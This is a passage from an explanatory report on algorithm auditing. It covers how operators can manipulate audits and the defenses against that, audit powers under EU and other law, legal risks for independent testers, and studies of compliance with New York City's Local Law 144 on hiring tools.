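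Prior knowledge can help when an auditor cannot test the system in secret. She collects cases with known correct answers and estimates how often an honest system of this type would get them right. If the official answers are wrong far more often, the operator may have altered them, though the system may also just be bad. A 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, cited by Godinot and colleagues, shows that this can expose manipulation as long as the operator doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. The auditor can also compare the official answers with a second source, such as records donated by users. If the two conflict, she has reason to investigate, but she still has to find out which one is wrong.

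For past decisions, the auditor should choose the sample herself. The operator numbers all its decisions and reports the total. She draws numbers at random, and the operator hands over the matching files. The operator could leave unfavorable cases off the list, so she also needs to check the total against an independent figure, such as the number of payments or letters sent.

Kroll and colleagues wanted engineers to build commitments into the system from the start. A commitment prevents the operator from substituting a different model later. For this to work in an audit, the operator has to publish its commitment before it learns the test cases. But an operator can commit to a special model for audits just as easily as to the real one.

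The operator can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from the committed model, without revealing the model. Some versions prove a fairness result for a whole set of cases, and Godinot and colleagues describe one that uses the data a system receives in use, which makes a special model for audits less useful. These proofs require a lot of computation, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers the amount still far too large for language models with tens of billions of weights.

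Bicakci instead proposes secure hardware, similar to the enclave that the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried out. In his example, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the scoring instructions secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but applicants need to know that the agency used the model it said it would.

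1. The processor isolates part of its memory, so that even the people running the computer can't read or change what is inside.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software and settings it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint, together with a random number from the auditor, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The random number shows that the operator has not sent her an old report.
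4. For each proposal, the system signs a record that links the original file, the text the model received, the model and scoring instructions, and the result.

If a rejected applicant appeals, an auditor can use this record to check whether the agency changed the score afterwards or used a different model. The applicant has to trust the manufacturer. Bicakci stresses that the record does not show whether the evaluation was fair or correct. The agency could also process some proposals on another computer, so a record for one proposal is not evidence about the others.

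### Auditors who work for the operator

All these defenses assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) examines what happens if some auditors secretly help the operator. It considers organizations, such as hospitals or employers, that audit a model together because each has too few cases to do so alone. They can't share their records, so each organization queries the model with its own cases and tells the others only how many people it tested in each group and how many got a positive answer. Adding up these counts gives the overall gap between the groups.

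The other auditors can't check the counts because they never see the queries. In one test, a language model labeled as toxic 21 percent of comments mentioning Christians and 44 percent of those mentioning Muslims. With 20 honest auditors and two dishonest ones, false counts made this 23-point gap appear to be within the permitted 5 points. Ignoring extreme reports to prevent this could also exclude accurate figures from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

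Biswas and colleagues therefore compare each auditor with her own past reports. The audit runs in rounds of 300 queries per auditor. An honest auditor draws at random from the same set of cases every time, so her rates should vary only by chance. A dishonest one who keeps adjusting her figures to cancel out the honest reports will be less consistent. If a new report is S standard deviations from what her earlier ones predict, the others multiply its counts by:

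w = 1 / (1 + S)²

A report one standard deviation away gets a weight of 1/4. The researchers cap S at 8, so the lowest possible weight is 1/81.

They tested the weights on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Between 1 and 19 dishonest auditors joined the 20 honest ones. Without a defense, the audit wrongly declared the model fair in 97 percent of runs. The weights reduced this to 3 percent, while using the median of the auditors' rates reduced it only to 24 percent. The weights were least reliable when the real gap was 6.3 points, just above the permitted 5, because a small shift could change the verdict. With 19 dishonest auditors, 20 percent of those audits wrongly passed the model.

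The experiment assumes that the operator can't recognize the honest auditors' queries, that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and that they keep adjusting their reports. An auditor who sent steady false figures from the start would look consistent, although Biswas and colleagues point out that she could no longer respond to the honest reports.

### Sound proofs about the wrong thing

An operator can also give honest answers to a test that measures the wrong thing. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies platforms that have to keep a published harm score below a limit. Suppose a classifier scores every recommended post from 0 to 1, and the average may not exceed 0.20. One wording of a harmful post scores 0.85, but another wording with the same meaning scores 0.10. A platform that recommended only the second version would pass, even though every recommendation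 was harmful.

The proposed solution is to group posts with the same meaning and give every post the highest score in its group. Both versions then score 0.85. If every harmful group scores at least that much, harmful posts can make up at most 23.5 percent (0.20 / 0.85) of a passing platform's recommendations. The method held up in simulations with invented data, but it depends on the auditor grouping the posts correctly. A cryptographic proof that the platform had calculated the original average correctly would not have revealed the problem.

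The auditor may also choose the wrong population. Suppose the welfare office uses its postcode rule in both of the hypothetical towns, and the agreed pool of cases comes from the town where 20 percent of each ethnic group lives in postcode 4100. The rule flags 13.6 percent of each group, so the office passes. The office has no reason to alter any answers, and secure hardware could confirm that it ran the same rule it uses everywhere. In the other town, that rule flags 28.8 percent of group B and 9.8 percent of group A.

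## Legal powers to audit, and legal risks for uninvited testers

To test the welfare office's rule on the second town, an auditor needs claims from that town, which the office may not want to hand over. A regulator may be able to order the office to provide them. A hired auditor has only the rights in her contract. An uninvited researcher has to use what is open to the public, and the operator's terms of use may forbid even that.

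### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

| Auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the operator's own staff | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Commissioned: an outside firm that the operator hires | The operator | The operator, unless a law sets it | The operator, unless a law requires publication |
| Official third party: a regulator or public audit office | Usually the state | The authority, within its legal mandate | The authority, subject to confidentiality rules |
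| Uninvited third party: a researcher, journalist or campaign group | Grants, donations or an employer such as a newspaper | The tester | The tester, at her own legal risk |

Internal auditors have the best access and can report a fault before launch, when it is easiest to repair. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that outsiders do not see their audits as credible or independent. The paper groups everyone else together as external auditors, from hired audit firms to civil society groups, and expects objective reports from all of them. This overlooks the client's influence over a hired firm. The firm may lose next year's contract after an unfavorable report, and the client can also limit what the firm examines. If Northpointe had hired an auditor to check only the precision of COMPAS, the auditor could have truthfully reported a good result without mentioning the false positive rates.

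*Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress set up in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI could make operators change auditors periodically, discipline auditors who break the standards, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

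Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that audit results may be inaccurate if the auditing organization lacks proper quality and independence controls, and recommends considering certification and accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify how organizations manage AI. However, this certification covers an operator's management procedures, not the behavior of each system, so a certified operator could still run a model that discriminates.

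Requiring accreditation can also keep out useful auditors such as ProPublica and Civio, which had none. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for an "audit ecosystem" of many different auditors, including researchers and civil society groups, who are independent of one another. It finds that the EU's AI Act does not create one. Lawmakers can have both accreditation and a wide range of auditors if they require accreditation only for audits that count as official proof of compliance and leave everyone free to run and publish other tests.

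### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding on essential public benefits. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance, so the quotes in the Italian audits fall outside these duties. For most of the listed uses, the vendor assesses its own system before selling it. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main ones that may need an outside assessment.

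National market surveillance authorities then supervise the systems in use. Most of these belong to the same network that checks the safety of toys and machinery, but financial supervisors cover banks, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies cover police, migration and court systems. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, sets out what they can demand:

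1. The vendor must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, as far as the authority needs them for its work.
2. The authority runs tests, audits and other checks based on this material.
3. It can demand the source code, with a reasoned request, only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only if the checks in step 2 have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

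A vendor can therefore contest a request for code by arguing that the authority has not tested enough. In a machine-learning system, the trained weights may matter more than the code, but Article 74 does not mention them. An authority that wants the weights would have to argue that they count as source code or documentation, or rely on its general powers.

One of those general powers suits black-box testing. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, authorities may acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An authority could sign up as an ordinary customer of a hiring tool, submit matched résumés, and later compare the results with those the vendor provides in an official audit.

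Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have less direct access. Under the 2026 amendments, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the vendor or operator if necessary. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, they can ask that authority to organize a technical test. An equality body that suspects a welfare office of discrimination therefore depends on another agency's staff and priorities.

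Most of these powers are of little use yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules apply, an authority can hardly show that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

The rules cover a system already on the market or in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis from a network of European digital rights groups, calls the amendments "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" and objects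 that they reopen hard-won protections of fundamental rights.

The same amendments strengthened enforcement in one area. The European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that run on their vendor's own general-purpose model (with exceptions such as police and border systems) and for AI in very large online platforms. For example, it would supervise the vendor of a hiring assistant built on that vendor's own language model. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve relevant data, and they can appoint independent outside auditors to help.

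The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require it by formal decision. In both cases, the company risks a fine for misleading answers. If a company refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day.

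### Audits, data access and inspections of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Under the detailed audit rules on EUR-Lex, each audit should cover the time since the end of the last audited period, so that no months go unexamined. The report goes to the Commission and the national regulator.

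These are commissioned audits: the platform chooses and pays the auditor. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the platform must also verify that its auditor is capable and independent. To limit the conflict of interest, the DSA bars firms that have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also prohibits a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accepting a fee that depends on the result.

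The auditor has to reach a "reasonable level of assurance". Lexaris, a legal database that reproduces the rules, defines this as high but not absolute confidence that the audit has not missed any misstatements, such as omissions or errors. The phrase comes from financial auditing and is harder to apply to a recommendation algorithm, because auditors have no equivalent of a bank balance to compare its outputs with.

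Researchers can get a platform's data in two ways, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where many platforms have their European headquarters. They can apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as public posts. For non-public data, they apply to the national regulator, which vets them and sends the platform a reasoned request. *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that article of the Digital Services Act, requires them to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

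The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides, so these researchers are in a stronger position than those who worked with Dailymotion, which could refuse any question. But journalists and campaigners without a research organization cannot use the vetted route. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) still said that researchers "will be able to" request vetted access. In December 2025, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hindered such research.

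The Commission can go further than the auditors and researchers. It can inspect a platform's premises, bring its own experts, and order the company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. These powers let it see evidence that the platform did not select.

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities can act before 2027 because the GDPR already covers most automated decisions about people, whether or not the software counts as AI. Under Article 58, an authority can carry out a data protection audit, demand any information it needs, enter premises and examine equipment. It can also impose a fine or ban the processing of data, which would shut down a system.

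The main rule it enforces on automated decisions is Article 22, which restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects made solely by automated means. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how regulators and courts have interpreted this rule. A clerk who approves every score without thinking does not count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the firm that calculates the score may also be liable.

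In 2025 the court also limited the use of trade secrets to avoid explaining decisions. An operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

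The largest case so far concerns Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, its software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and blocked some permanently for persistently low ratings. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that 171 French drivers complained to their national authority through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

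Dutch regulators fined Uber €824,990,000, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (August 2026). They found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told the drivers enough about this. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

To reach its two findings, the authority had to establish whether a person took part in the decision and what Uber told its drivers. It could learn both from documents and staff, without measuring how often the software was wrong. Finding out whether a system accused one ethnic group of fraud more often than another would require the kinds of test described in the earlier sections. Uber could have met the requirement for human involvement by having staff properly review each case, without changing the model.

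In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will examine tools for screening candidates, particularly whether employers respect the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and the related right of access. The announcement does not mention testing the tools for discrimination, though Article 58 would allow an authority to do so.

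Rijo reports that California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. The UK, by contrast, relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. It now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

### Public audit offices

Most countries have a public audit office that examines how the government spends money and runs its programs. It chooses its own topics, reports to parliament and can usually compel an agency to hand over records. This makes it one of the auditors best placed to examine welfare and tax systems.

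In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, for colleagues who had never audited such a system. It covers project management, data, model development and the model's use in practice. An accompanying spreadsheet serves as a checklist. It lists questions for each risk and the staff who should be able to answer them, such as the project leader, the data scientist or the caseworker who uses the result. An auditor can therefore begin with interviews and documents, then decide which parts of the system need testing or rebuilding.

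The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its own framework, which covers governance, the model and data, privacy, computer security and ethics. In 2022 it applied the framework to nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using, and three met all the basic requirements. Two of the agencies that failed had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what.

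The Dutch office followed this in 2024 with a survey of 70 government organizations, which reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The nine detailed reviews done earlier therefore cover only a small part of what the government runs. The European Court of Auditors devoted its ECA Journal (2026) to AI. One article, by three members of the Dutch office's staff, discusses how digital change affects audit offices, and others discuss the auditors' own use of AI.

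Audit offices generally cannot examine a private employer or lender, and they cannot order an agency to switch a system off. They depend on parliament and the press to act on their reports. They may also lack access to a vendor's model if the agency never obtained it.

### Writing audit rights into the contract

An agency that buys a system can secure access for auditors before it signs the contract. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government has revised several times since 2019, requires this when a federal agency uses proprietary software for automated decisions. The government must retain the right to access and test the system, including every released version, if needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorize outsiders to carry out the review. It must also protect the material from unauthorized disclosure, so the vendor keeps its trade secrets.

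Amsterdam's standard purchase clauses deal with the same concern by separating two kinds of information. The vendor routinely supplies general information about how it built the system, but discloses the technical details mainly for an audit.

A bare right to audit may be of little use in practice. If the welfare office bought its fraud model, its contract would also need to settle several points that have caused trouble in other audits:

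- **Testing:** the vendor provides a copy of the current version that accepts invented claims, with no cap on queries low enough to rule out a reliable sample.
- **Records:** the vendor stores the version, inputs, score and result for every decision, and gives notice of updates.
- **Auditors:** the agency can send an auditor of its choice, and the vendor cannot veto her or approve her questions.
- **Publication:** the auditor can publish her methods and results after removing narrowly defined secrets.
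- **Repair:** the vendor has to correct faults by a fixed date, and the agency can otherwise leave without penalty.

A large national agency can insist on such terms more easily than a small town that is buying a standard product. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify the risks. The committee therefore wants the law to make whoever is best able to prevent the harm responsible for it.

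Its report, published in September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Many UK regulators already deal with some harms from AI, but nobody coordinates them, and people whose cases no regulator covers may get no redress. The committee's examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The government had two months to respond.

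Australia's plans grew out of Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government reform the law on automated decisions and consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including their technical workings and fairness. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a legal framework in late 2024. An auditor with statutory powers would not need to rely on the terms each agency had negotiated with its vendor.

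### Testing without permission

An uninvited tester has none of these rights, and her first problem is usually the website's terms of service. Many websites forbid fake accounts and automated access, as YouTube does with a few exceptions, so signing up as an invented customer or scraping pages can breach a contract. The operator may close her account or sue her. Even if the operator would probably win little in court, a university or small nonprofit may not be able to afford the defense.

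*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) gives several examples of companies putting legal pressure on researchers. Spotify threatened researchers with legal action for violating its terms. AlgorithmWatch shut down a study of Instagram after threats from the platform's owner, Facebook (now Meta). Volunteers in the study used a browser plug-in to share what appeared in their feeds. Facebook argued that this violated its terms and the GDPR, because the feeds contained other people's posts.

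In the United States, testers also feared prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, an anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, creating a fake profile on a site that bans them could be a crime. Christian Sandvig, lead author on the paper *Auditing Algorithms*, and several others sued the government over this in 2016. Two of the plaintiffs, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the rankings were discriminatory.

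In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington decided that violating the terms of such websites would not break this law. The researchers therefore did not risk prosecution under it, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects their work. The ruling concerns one statute, does not bind other courts, and does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* summarizes it too broadly, as meaning that nobody can prosecute researchers for audits with fake accounts.

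The Supreme Court took a similar approach a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, even though his purpose was forbidden. It left open whether a limit that appears only in a contract or policy can ever make access unauthorized. A tester who gets around a password or another technical barrier is at much greater risk than one who only ignores the terms of service.

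Even a careful tester can break data protection law in Europe, as Le Merrer and colleagues explain. A tester who collects real résumés from the web and submits them to a hiring tool is processing personal data, and may need the consent of the people concerned. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, and under French criminal law anyone who collects personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means can face five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Using invented résumés avoids most of this risk. EU copyright law has an exception for researchers who mine data for non-commercial purposes, but only if they had lawful access to it.

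Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to black-box tests than to requests for code. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows a person to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. An operator might respond that its terms of service forbid this, in which case the dispute would again be about the contract.

Giving false information in a government benefit claim can itself be an offense, even when the purpose is to test the system. Most uninvited testers of welfare systems are therefore limited to public records requests and decisions that real claimants share with them.

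### Taking the results to court

A tester who finds discrimination may still be unable to sue. Under French civil procedure, which Le Merrer and colleagues examined in 2022, a claimant needs a personal interest in the case, such as avoiding a loss. A researcher who sends a lender 2,000 invented applications has not lost a loan herself, so she needs a real applicant who has, or an organization that the law allows to sue on such people's behalf.

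The judge then has to decide whether to admit the evidence. French courts have traditionally excluded evidence obtained illegally or unfairly, but they make an exception if the breach was necessary to support the claim and proportionate to what was at stake. France's highest civil court, sitting in full, confirmed in December 2023 that this exception can cover even unfairly obtained evidence. A tester therefore improves her chances by choosing the method that infringes the fewest rights. If she scraped 50,000 customer profiles when 500 invented ones would have answered the question, the judge may find that the breach was not necessary.

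Le Merrer and colleagues advise telling the operator about the problem before going to court. Telling the operator is also the fastest way to get the problem fixed. But an operator that learns of the test may correct only the cases the tester tried, or block her account, so she should save all the evidence before contacting the operator.

Whistleblower laws offer little protection to uninvited testers. The EU's 2019 directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, such as an engineer at the vendor. It does not cover an outside researcher who found the same breach by sending queries, although individual countries may extend the protection. An insider who leaks a document may therefore be safer than an outsider who reveals the same fault by testing a public website.

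### Safe harbors and operators' objections

Several proposals would give testers a safe harbor, meaning protection from legal action if they follow certain rules. *Opening Black Boxes*, by the US consumer organization Consumer Reports, recommends changes to computer-misuse, contract and copyright law, along with safe harbors for good-faith research in particular cases. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* goes further and proposes that the law explicitly allow audits, so that platforms could no longer forbid them in their terms of service.

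In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. A suspension can end a study even without a lawsuit. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a related policy that they should not bring charges over good-faith research into security flaws, but it does not clearly cover tests for discrimination in hiring.

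Operators have some good reasons to resist testing. Spammers, fraudsters and competitors who want to copy a system also use fake accounts and scraping, and an operator often cannot tell them from researchers. A test can also harm other people, for example if an employer wastes time on fictitious applicants. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* reports Sandvig's answer to the complaint about costs, which is that large platforms would usually not notice the extra queries. That is convincing for a few thousand searches on a major platform but less so for a small agency's server.

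Privacy is the most serious objection, since researchers can also misuse or leak data, but companies can use it as a pretext. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with volunteers' help, citing its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission replied that the agreement did not require this and allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

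A safe harbor can answer many of these objections by setting conditions. It could require testers to limit the number of queries, use invented people where possible, keep only the personal data they need, and give the operator time to fix security flaws before publishing. A regulator could decide who qualifies, as under the DSA, but vetting takes time and may exclude journalists. If registration lets the operator learn which accounts belong to testers, the operator could also treat those accounts differently, as in a declared audit. The regulator could prevent this by keeping the list confidential and giving it to the operator only in a dispute.

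When researchers repeated the Italian insurance audit, the website blocked their automated queries. Nobody sued them, so legal protection alone would not have helped.

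## Mandatory audits in practice: hiring tools in New York and online platforms in the EU

Operators can block uninvited testers from their websites, but they can be required by law to pay for an audit and publish the result. Since July 2023, New York City has required this of employers that use certain hiring software. The first audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024.

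### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice, and now enforces the law. To comply, an employer has to take five steps.

1. **Decide whether the law covers the tool.** The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains what DCWP's rules mean by this. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion.
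2. **Hire an independent auditor every year.** The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the result.
3. **Have the auditor calculate the rates.** If the tool selects people, she calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, she calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. She then works out the impact ratios by dividing each rate by the highest one.
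4. **Publish a summary.** It goes on the careers pages of the employer's website.
5. **Notify candidates.** The notice says that the employer uses such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and city guidance does not require employers to act on a bad result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

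The first step gives employers a lot of discretion, and only they know how they weigh a tool's score against other criteria. Suppose an employer bases its decisions 40 percent on a tool's score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on a written test. The law covers the tool because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, though the model is the same and still affects who gets hired.

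### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying while the city was drafting the rules.

The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses suitable people, so a tool that picked applicants at random could get excellent results. It doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process either, such as who saw the job advertisement or how interviewers treated the applicants the tool selected. Candidates who ask for a human reviewer instead have no figures on that reviewer's bias.

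When a tool gives scores, an audit that uses the median can miss a large gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, 140 men and 60 women. The selection rates are then 14 and 6 percent, for a ratio of 0.43, but the published audit would show only the ratio of 1.

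Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. She can leave out some of the historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as she discloses the omission.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' profiles on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

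The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

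A missing audit has at least seven possible explanations, and not all are breaches, so it does not follow that some 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law.

| Why the students may have found nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
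| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary has to be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law.

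Employers also have a financial reason to keep an audit private. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths benchmark. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers withholding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

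### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. Reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios on average, and an audit with many ratios can easily include a low one, sometimes by chance. The later result shows that employers published some unfavorable audits. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined.

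The quality of the data varied greatly. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16 percent used test data, which the rules allow if there are too few real records. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. Some auditors created test data by having a program give each applicant a random score. About half of every group will then score above the median, however the tool treats real people, so these audits did not test the tool.

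An employer may also rely on records pooled from several companies that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain some of the same results. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but if one company interviews the top 10 percent of scorers and another interviews the top half, the combined figures won't accurately describe either company.

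The audits also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. The rules require auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

The most common problem was missing information about the applicants, which affected 83 percent of the audits. In some, the applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

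s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 60 percent, higher than the men's.

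On this calculation, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

### An audit of the enforcer

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

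DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few people would complain, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved.

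DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the publication of results. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

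DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had already published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore came from companies that had made some effort to comply, and neither review covered those that had published nothing. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to examine the companies most likely to provide such evidence.

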